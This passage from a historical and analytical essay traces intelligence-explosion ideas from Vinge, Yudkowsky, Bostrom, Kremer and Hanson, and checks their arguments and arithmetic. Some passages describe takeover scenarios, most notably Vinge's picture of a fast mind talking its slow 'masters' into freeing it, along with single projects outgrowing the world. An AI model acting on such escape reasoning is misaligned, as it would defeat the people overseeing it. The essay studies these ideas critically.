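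This argument requires several competitors close enough that anyone who holds back loses. It is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but its strength against a general ban depends on whether governments could detect each other's projects, which Vinge did not discuss. If they could, a government might hold back without fearing that a rival would secretly overtake it.

He also did not claim that the winner would keep its lead. He remarked that in today's world, losers adopt the winners' tricks and winners absorb the losers into their enterprises. This is an argument against locality, although he made it to suggest that people no longer need to see competition as deadly.

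In comments from 2003, published in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge described a worse form of competition. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control would take only a few hundred hours. He thought the most nightmarish version might come from an arms race between two nations, each with its own Manhattan Project for superhuman power. The equivalent of decades of human espionage might be compressed into the last few hours. Even this scenario has two projects, and espionage could give the trailing project the leader's discoveries.

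He contrasted this with a "soft takeoff" over decades or more than a century. The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Max More had already disputed one of Vinge's claims about timing, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

### The case for amplifying people

Vinge wrote in 1993 that when people speak of creating superhuman intelligence, "they are usually imagining an AI project." He thought this overlooked intelligence amplification, his name for raising human ability through computer interfaces and networks. He considered every improvement in how well people access or communicate information a small increase over natural intelligence. He estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

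Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier road than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people, so building on human abilities ought to be easier than working out what they are and then constructing a machine that has them. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and using local networks to make a group more effective than its members, as a kind of "combination organism". He also asked for decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it. Vinge thought such partnerships could themselves lead to the singularity, whereas Good had expected them only as a stage before the ultraintelligent machine.

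Vinge's argument works better for networks than for direct links to the brain. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a channel alongside the existing senses would be much harder, and might require growing the connection in an embryo. The internet needed no surgery, and thousands of people were already improving it. He thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else on his list.

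It is less clear that amplification would run away, because amplified people would have to build better amplifiers, and build each one faster than the last. Vinge's best example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the time would collapse under their own complexity without the help administrators got from Usenet's "group mind". That is evidence that a network of people can keep computers working, but not that it can design a better network.

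Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer, since people would take part in the change, but he could not conclude that it was. Enhancing individuals might create a "sinister elite" with instincts that evolved for deadly competition, whereas a machine built from scratch might be more benign.

### Minds that merge and change size

Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-equivalent minds that run faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be a difference in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Chalmers's speed explosion would produce only the weak kind unless the faster minds designed better ones.

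Vinge thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind composed of many simpler parts. Some parts would be very competent, and some might be the closest thing left to a human being. Such entities could communicate at many bandwidths, including some far higher than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

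This makes the number of minds at least as uncertain as in Good's 1962 essay. Vinge thought the idea of "isolated, immutable minds" joined by slow links would become outdated in the new era, and suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. Good had used nearly the same test to decide whether several machines were one. Suppose that a thousand linked programs merge for an hour to solve a problem and then separate. By a bandwidth test, there is one mind during that hour and a thousand afterwards, even if the programs' ownership and control stay the same.

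Vinge kept the distributed routes on his list. In a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) cited Good's paper only under the heading that asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. He listed separately an internet that attains life and intelligence, very successful "fine-grained distributed systems", and intelligence amplification through interfaces or biology. He also called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He preferred amplification and the internet mainly because they might let large numbers of thoughtful people keep up with events. He still thought hard takeoffs plausible, even likely, and suggested one might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment. In 2012 he gave a talk called "Group Minds", which appears in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

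### What a single-machine reading can use

Some parts of the 1993 essay suggest a single machine. Vinge quoted Good's argument at length, including the condition that the machine be docile, and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Because Vinge endorsed Good's argument, a reader could easily take the ultraintelligent machine as Vinge's own picture of the event and forget that he had just listed three routes that depend on people or networks.

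In another such passage, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for them. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. The prisoner is alone, but the argument would be at least as strong with a hundred prisoners. It shows the danger of a large difference in speed, and does not require one machine to have outgrown the rest of the world.

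Vinge describes the singularity's arrival in two ways within a few lines, without choosing between them. In the first, researchers who were only adjusting some parameters are surprised to find that their latest model is awake, which could happen in one laboratory. In the second, computers are so widespread and connected that it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole" had woken up. Sandberg later distinguished these possibilities as a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off, and a global one, which involves the whole economy.

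Vinge's essay supports the idea of a lineage, in which each generation of greater intelligence may create the next, and it allows for a local intelligence explosion. It gives little support to the claim that one project must keep the gains, and its picture of minds that copy and merge is hard to reconcile with one lasting machine. Even so, at least one 2026 paper cites Vinge for the idea of a single vast mind.

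Vinge sometimes gave a shorter version. In remarks to Kevin Kelly for *Wired* in 1995, reproduced by Elon University, he called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon make, or cause to be made, machines smarter than any human. This version leaves out networks, interfaces and biology, but still refers to "machines" in the plural. Later summaries narrowed the idea to a single machine. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, Vinge used "singularity" for the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine" in *Omni* in January 1993. The correct year is 1983, and the phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" comes from the title of Good's paper.

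## 1996 to 2007: a program that rewrites itself, and superintelligence defined as one intellect

Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about Vinge's singularity as a teenager, on a mailing list for Extropians, people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In 1996 he based his argument on the speed of computers. By 1999 he was writing about a program that rewrites its own source code. During the same years, Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in a way that allows a network of computers but excludes companies and the scientific community.

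### The argument from computing speed

In November 1996 Robin Hanson suggested on the list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve. In a message titled *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that nobody needs greater smartness, only "recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling would take two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Once computers did the research, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, and the computers would reach infinite speed in four years. He claimed this would be enough for any task, however steeply its difficulty rose.

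Hanson (1996) replied the next day, under the same title, that computer power is not smartness and that the claim of a doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. The second objection is more damaging, because designing faster computers might get harder. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, researchers who think twice as fast will still need two calendar years for it. Growth then remains exponential and never reaches infinity.

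Yudkowsky published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" that week, according to his announcement (1996). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a version in which he asked what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research" and went through the same series of doublings. He estimated that computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain in 2021. His argument involves multiple AIs, which could work for any number of firms.

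### Better software on fixed hardware

Max More, who had already disputed Vinge's timing, doubted that human-level AI would immediately lead to something far more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered it by moving the feedback from hardware to software.

He related a program's intelligence to its power, which is the amount of computing it has, and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. In the short term, power is constant or has a maximum, "even if that maximum is the entire Internet". But a more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence.

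Yudkowsky described the loop in words, but a simple series shows how it behaves. Suppose that every gain in intelligence lets the program find changes that bring a further gain k times as large. An initial gain of 1 then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. The program is then stuck. If k stays at 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky called the level of intelligence at which the reaction sustains itself the "Transcend Point".

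He expected the program to get stuck at least once before reaching it, most likely when it could speed up its routines but did not understand its own architecture. His precedent was Lenat's Eurisko, which could not program itself for new domains. He guessed that a program that got past this obstacle would improve sharply and pass the human level without stopping. It would also have advantages no person has. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with the chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to some square and then examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

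Yudkowsky also strengthened More's objection. He observed that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind. He replied to this objection that genes and low-level processes, rather than people themselves, wire human brains, so humans have never tried the loop. This weakens the evidence for a bottleneck at the human level, but it isn't evidence that k is above 1 for a program.

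He repeatedly conceded that More could be right, and much depended on how inefficient the first version was. If that version needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain just to run, it could reduce that requirement enormously once it understood itself. If human programmers had already written efficient code, it might stay at about the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought that delay would last at most ten years.

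### Why the subject became one program

In a message titled *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, repeating this until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

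An explosion in hardware would involve many people. Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that designing a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. A program that rewrites itself needs only its own code and time on a computer, without a factory, customers or colleagues. Nobody else has to be involved until the hardware runs out, and by then the AI may be able to make its own.

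The loop is self-contained only if the code leaves a lot of room for improvement, the program can understand the parts that matter, and it can quickly test whether a change has helped. The last two conditions suited the hand-written AI programs Yudkowsky had in mind, but they suit a system trained on large amounts of data less well, because much of what it can do is not written in its source code. Developers may have to train another system to find out whether a new training method works, and Ord estimates that such improvements take months.

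Even a completely self-contained loop would not keep the gains in one project, because anyone with a copy of the code and a large enough computer could run it too. Yudkowsky at first intended to give the code away.

### From an industry to a private team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a true mind was too complex for a single project to build with the money it could realistically expect to raise. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core architecture as open-source software, like Linux. In his plan, an industry would grow around it, beginning with tools for writing and debugging programs. Companies would try out new ideas, and if the AI could learn or improve itself, their computers would generate improvements that everyone could share.

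A single project would carry out only the last stage, running the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had earlier wanted to run this "Last Program" across the internet. He gave up that plan largely because such a public effort would be a tempting target for regulation or protest. He moved the explosion to a single installation without arguing that it would work better there.

He set a target of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he thought nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity. The goal was "at least one transhuman" with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and take the next step. This goal concerns who ends up in charge and comes close to Bostrom's singleton, although "at least one" allows for several.

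In July 2000, Yudkowsky and his supporters got the nonprofit that the plan had called for, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He then added a note to the plan saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not intend to work by open-source methods, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He reasoned that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a team to build one with fewer resources. He based this on his own design paper, announced that May in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), rather than on a working program. He kept the industry as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

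The self-rewriting AI is much the same in both versions of the plan, but his estimate of the work needed to build it changed, and with it the number of people who would take part.

### The loop, step by step

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account as a research fellow at the institute, in a book chapter that is mostly a theory of how general intelligence works. To explain how a seed AI would differ from earlier kinds of progress, he divided a process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the material builds on itself but the improver stays roughly constant. Human culture is his example, since each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, while the brains that acquire it hardly change. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. As Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General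 Intelligence*, describes it, the process in a seed AI would go as follows:

1. Programmers build a crude but complete mind, whose parts already work together.
2. The AI uses what little intelligence it has to improve small parts of itself, where the programmers can supply a clear measure of success.
3. Each part it improves is now partly its own work. If the AI later becomes more intelligent, by its own efforts or the programmers', then a better designer is available for that part, and may improve it again.
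4. While the AI has taken over only a few parts, these second-round gains are small and need not produce a third round. They spread further as it takes over more of its own design.
5. At some point, the improvements it can see at one level of intelligence are enough to carry it to the next level, where it can see new ones. Progress can then continue without the programmers.

Yudkowsky compared the last step to a row of dominoes. The size of any one improvement matters less than whether the improvements are close enough together for each to set off the next.

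For most of this sequence, a team and its program improve as a unit. Yudkowsky described a first stage in which the AI is no more useful than an optimising compiler, a tool that makes code run faster without changing what it does. Later it improves a handful of components, then does a significant share of the work while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity. In the last stage he described in detail, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Later summaries left out the programmers. For example, *Seed AI*, a wiki entry that lists the chapter among its references, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its code "without human intervention".

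Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect the AI to overtake its programmers. First, he argued that people are bad at programming because they did not evolve to do it. He compared a programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to place each pixel by reasoning. An AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general ability. Second, he thought it would be too great a coincidence if progress stopped at exactly the level of humans, the first species able to study its own evolution.

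The argument from coincidence is a good argument against progress halting permanently at the human level, but it doesn't establish how much further progress would go, or how fast. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how quickly it would proceed. He said that strong self-improvement was unlike any known process, so past growth was no guide to it. He thought one could not conclude from human culture that a seed AI would improve at least exponentially at first, or at most exponentially later on.

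The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is also less sharp for groups than for brains. A laboratory that acquires better computers, and uses them to design better ones, improves its ability to do research without changing anyone's brain. Vinge had counted such gains as small increases in intelligence. If they count, a community can also improve itself strongly, though its human members may limit how far it can improve.

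### One large AI or several

The chapter also argues briefly for putting all of a project's hardware into one AI. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to share thoughts, memories and skills directly, so the distinction between a group and an individual might be peculiar to human minds. He thought projects might never choose to divide their hardware among several AIs. He argued that people cooperate because nobody can make a bigger human, and that six humans have "a fair advantage" over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

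Solomonoff had come to a similar view of large machines by 1985. The comparison with chimpanzees illustrates that view, but human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size, so it cannot show how a larger share of hardware would affect an AI whose design stayed the same. Several AIs might also be useful for trying different approaches, although Yudkowsky thought one AI could simulate different points of view internally.

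Yudkowsky's argument applies within a single project. If forty projects followed his advice and each built one large AI, there would still be forty AIs. A project's one AI might also depend on outsiders, since he expected that a project with an important result might attract new funding and buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (1997) set out to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. The December 1997 version defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It might be one digital computer, a number of interconnected computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue.

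Bostrom revised *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in October 1998 and added postscripts until 2008. The current text keeps that definition and adds a paragraph that excludes companies and the scientific community from superintelligence, although they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom wrote that they are not intellects and that a single brain far outdoes them in many fields. Nobody can chat with "the scientific community" and get immediate replies, for example.

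The first reason depends on a separate account of what makes something an intellect. The second is a usable test. A company can put an employee on the telephone, but the caller gets only that employee's knowledge, not the whole staff's. A thousand AI systems that shared their memories fast enough might answer with everything they jointly knew. They would then probably qualify, as an ensemble of networked computers. So the test depends on how well the parts of a group work together, as in Good's and Vinge's remarks about bandwidth, not on how many there are.

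The process that produces a superintelligence involves several AIs in both versions:

| | Version of December 1997 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and science | Not mentioned in the definition | Not superintelligences |
| Feedback loop | AI helps to construct better AI | AIs help to construct better AIs |
| Copying skills between AIs | Might be possible | Might be possible, and would spare later AIs the training |
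| Merging the best parts of several AIs into one | Might be possible | Depends on how people build them |

Bostrom was comparing computers with brains, so he had a good reason to set a standard that an individual brain could also meet. His definition is less suitable for deciding whether an intelligence explosion has happened. Suppose a laboratory of people and AIs did a century's research every month but still took a day to give outsiders a considered answer. The laboratory might fail Bostrom's test while changing the world more than many systems that passed it.

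### Three schools and a chain reaction

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for several different ideas. In a post published by the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (MIRI, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise predictions | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
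| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what a more intelligent being will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future is predictable and that the new minds will not speed up the trend.

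Yudkowsky illustrated his own school's core claim with humans who have brain-computer interfaces. He thought they would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. This example involves no self-rewriting program, and any number of people could take part.

In the strong claim, Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This average corresponds to k in the earlier series. An average above 1 does not guarantee fast growth. At an average of 1.01, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 70 rounds, which takes 70 days at one round a day or 70 years at one round a year. Yudkowsky therefore also had to assume that progress would run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons.

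The average also depends on whose improvements one counts. Suppose that each improvement in a laboratory triggers 0.4 further improvements there and 0.7 in other laboratories that learn of it. The total is 1.1, so the research community as a whole has a runaway chain reaction. A laboratory that cut itself off would average only 0.4, and its progress would soon stop. One project can outgrow the world by itself only if the average inside that project exceeds 1. Yudkowsky argued for this at length from 2008 onwards, but the 2007 post does not address it.

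### Good's argument in new words

Yudkowsky put Good first in his 2007 list of advocates, but his 2002 account did not mention Good, even in the bibliography. It cited Vinge, Moravec, Minsky and others as having speculated that superhuman AI would soon follow human-level AI.

On his personal website, Yudkowsky later credited Good with coining "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, become more intelligent and continue until it was far beyond any human. Good did coin the phrase, but the idea of an AI rewriting its source code is Yudkowsky's own. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs better machines, and when it improves itself, it does so by adding equipment.

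It is hard to say when he first put it this way, because the web page is undated and its parts come from different years. The page includes a forecast that a book will appear in late 2006, a link to the September 2007 post, and the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Singularity Institute adopted in 2013.

In his 2013 paper on the economics of the explosion, Yudkowsky summarised Good's thesis as a machine that builds a smarter version of itself. This is closer to the original because the machine builds something. But "a smarter version of itself" still suggests one machine that continues through every step. A reader who knew only these paraphrases would have little reason to ask how many better machines Good's first machine might design, or who would own them.

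## 1993 to 2008: accounts in which the whole economy accelerates

Good and Yudkowsky described a future acceleration, while economists had a past one to explain. World population and output grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the first, even though no machines were designing better machines. Michael Kremer attributed this acceleration to the growing number of people. Robin Hanson used much the same history to ask how fast an economy with intelligent machines might grow.

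### More people, more ideas

Economists call an idea nonrival because any number of people can use it at once. Finding it takes the same effort however many people use it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The second, which Thomas Malthus had argued, is that over most of history better technology increased the population rather than income per person.

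In the simplest version, output is Apᵅ, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Population rises until output per person falls back to a fixed level, which makes population grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate gp, where g is the research productivity of one person. Together these give

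(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population, p, is therefore proportional to p. Multiplying both sides by p makes dp/dt proportional to p², which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2.

Kremer's population estimates go back a million years and fit this pattern until recently. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people.

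With that slope, and the 3 billion people alive in 1960, the formula gives an infinite population in about 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and put the day at Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer remarked that this was presumably in jest. Population growth instead slowed after the 1960s. Kremer explained this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. When technology improves faster than births can keep up, incomes rise, and richer parents eventually have fewer children.

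A correlation between two growing quantities is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had mostly cut off from each other around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans restored contact.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
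| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer's ranking of technology matched the order of land area exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

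The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a few cases, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could help explain the ranking. The model fits the ranking better than it fits the population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to make growth about six times as sensitive to population as it was in the long-run data. Even then, the model predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas.

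In Kremer's account, new ideas allow the population to grow, and a larger population produces more ideas. This feedback stops when greater wealth no longer leads to more people. Kremer did not discuss machines, but machines that could do research might restart the feedback, because their owners could build as many as they could afford.

### What return on investment an explosion needs

Hanson approached the question through investment. In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. With a typical attitude to risk, his model comes down to three equations:

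r = d + g

r = iR

g + n = sR

In the first, people lend only if the market return r makes up for their impatience, d, and for their expecting to be richer later because consumption per person grows at rate g. In the second, R is the total return on the worst project anyone still funds, and i is the fraction of that return the investor keeps. The rest goes to other people, such as those who copy an improvement. In the third, n is population growth and s is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital.

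Writing q for s/i and eliminating r and R gives

g = (qd − n)/(1 − q)

Growth becomes explosive as q approaches 1. Hanson put d at 3% and n at 1.4%, and somewhat arbitrarily set i at one half. The first row below is his estimate for 1995, and the other two rows are calculated from the formula.

| q | Growth per person, g | Market return, r | Total return on the worst funded project, R |
|---|---|---|---|
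| 0.68 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 13% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 157% | 160% | 320% |

Hanson argued that one spectacular invention does little to raise the market rate of return, because investors race to be first with any promising project and keep joining the race until they expect only the ordinary return. Microsoft earned a great deal from its dominant operating system, but rival firms had earlier spent heavily trying to win that position. To speed up the economy, a technology must create so many good projects that even the worst of them pays well.

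It must also avoid bottlenecks. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still have to pay for its transport, which made up most of the price. Hanson thought any single technology was unlikely to meet these conditions quickly. All new technologies combined might meet them by about 2150, if q kept rising as it had since 1750. That date is very uncertain, because Hanson inferred the past values of q from growth rates using the same equations, and his growth rate for 1750 came from two countries.

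### Asking Vinge what would speed up

A few months later Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's singularity. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 people he invited to comment, including Good. Good did not comment, but thirteen of the others did. Vinge replied to each, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998.

Vinge had compared faster computers with the human ability to imagine the results of an action before trying it. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do, and asked which measure of progress Vinge meant. Hanson thought the growth rate of world output fit the claim poorly, because it had risen greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and then changed little in the twentieth century as computers became enormously faster.

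Hal Finney, another participant, suggested that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking for their speed to have a noticeable effect. That is a reasonable answer to the second problem. Finney also doubted that output was the right measure, since laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

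A week into the debate, Hanson proposed a measure that applies to any mixture of people and machines. By this measure, a mind is smarter if it can earn more for its work. The singularity would then mean that money invested in better computer labour doubled quickly, even when most of the economy was already investing in it. He said an analysis would persuade him if it began with the actual record of returns on hardware and software and identified what would change.

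Vinge restated the idea as two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that the resulting progress would be harder to understand. He denied that anything would become infinite. In reply to Max More, he sketched a future in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance. He did not assert that this was true, but in such a future the answer to Hanson's question would determine whether progress looked exponential or merely steady.

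### Machines as extra workers

Hanson's own analysis used a standard model of economic growth in which machines eventually become able to do human jobs. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wrote output as

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

where A is again technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. L is labour, which is the sum of human workers, H, and machines able to replace them, U. While computers are expensive, nobody buys the second kind and U is zero. Ordinary computers then make workers more productive, and wages rise. Once the price falls far enough, investors buy machine workers too.

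Let a be the growth rate of technology, h the growth rate of the human population and c the rate at which computer prices fall. Output grows steadily at these rates:

Before machine workers: (a + αh + γc)/(1 − β − γ)

After: (a + (α + γ)c)/(1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, so the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

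The numerator becomes five times as large, because labour used to grow with the human population and now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator roughly halves, because the economy can now produce workers as well as factories. If people still insisted on humans for some jobs, leaving human labour with an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

Human wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices unless such demand supports them, but people who own a fixed share of the world's capital could still become very rich.

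No machine in this model is more intelligent than a person. Hanson stressed that there is "no special date" when machine intelligence arrives. In a version with many kinds of job, machines first take over the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. With plausible numbers, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

Hanson assumed a schedule for falling computer prices that does not depend on who does the research, so machines do not improve machines in his model, and it does not describe an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He also tried a variant in which experience of production improves technology. Reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 in this variant cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth was impossible. A model this sensitive can show that an acceleration is possible,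 but small errors in its inputs would ruin any forecast of how fast it would happen. Hanson relied on the more cautious version.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson based his boldest forecasts on historical data. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used 54 estimates of world output, most of them compiled by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. Hanson proposed that output grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, for a very long time until a faster way of growing takes over, whereas Kremer's curve accelerates continuously.

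He fitted this idea in two ways. In the first, he simply added exponential curves together, so that the fastest eventually dominates. In the second, he combined an old curve x with a new curve y as

(xᵇ + yᵇ)^(1/b)

where a large b means a sudden switch and a b near zero means a very gradual one. The switch from foraging to farming came out as fairly sudden, with b = 2.4, perhaps because the two competed for the same land. For industry b was only 0.094, which suggests that industry and farming helped each other.

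| Way of growing | Doubling time, added curves | Doubling time, combined curves |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The two fits are about equally good, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. They differ on industry because the industrial revolution is unfinished in the combined curves. In those curves, the economy of the late 1990s was doubling about every 15 years and speeding up toward a doubling every 6.3 years.

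In that part of the fit, the industrial curve overtakes the old one in 2020, when the formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was well below that, and Hanson himself remarked in 2008 that world growth had been relatively steady since 1950.

### The forecast of a week to a month

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson gave the economy's doubling time as a quarter of a million years before farming, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. By his figures, farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 60 times. He wrote that if another jump of that size came, the world economy would double "in somewhere from a week to a month."

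Fifteen years is about 5,480 days. Dividing by 60 gives 91 days, and dividing by 250 gives 22 days, so the range should be three weeks to three months.

Hanson may have started from the shorter doubling time. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes him as saying that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives 38 days and 9 days, which is close to a month and a week. But the factor of 60 comes from comparing doubling times of 900 and 15 years. If industry doubles output every 6.3 years, it grows 144 times as fast as farming did, and the range becomes 9 to 16 days, which agrees with the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson had published earlier for the combined curves. The six-year figure therefore gives a range of about a week to a month only if one mixes numbers from two different fits.

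The choice of fit matters much more than this slip. The added curves include the unnamed 58-year period, so they also contain two small jumps, by factors of about 15 and 4. Hanson calculated that the next doubling time could then be from 0.05 to 4 years. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. He preferred the combined curves, but they did worse in a test using only data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, while the combined curves predicted 22-fold growth and the added curves predicted 35-fold.

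Hanson's economic model does not reach these speeds either. Its cautious version makes growth about ten times faster, well short of 60. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argued that the economy could plausibly double about every month, because factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months and only the supply of workers holds them back.

The date of the jump is even less certain. Economic output doubled about nine times under foraging before farming took over, and seven or eight times under farming. It had doubled ten times under industry by 2008, so the next jump looked overdue. Hanson got a date of about 2075 by comparing industry with the 16 doublings in the size of the largest animal brains before humans appeared, although brain size and economic output are different measures.

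### Two jumps and some guesses about the Stone Age

In 2008 Hanson counted only two jumps in human output, and these are the two ends of the range of 60 to 250. Even if all such jumps followed the same statistical pattern, a third would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Hanson allowed for perhaps two earlier transitions, in the growth of brains and of the universe, but called them very speculative. In the abstract of the October 2000 version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era.

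The early data are also poor. Nobody measured output for most of history, so DeLong estimated it from population, assuming that consumption per person hardly changed. Kremer and Hanson both relied on population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind the atlas and similar books as "educated guess-work". Other authorities give roughly similar numbers, but DeLong warned in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that this does not make the numbers correct.

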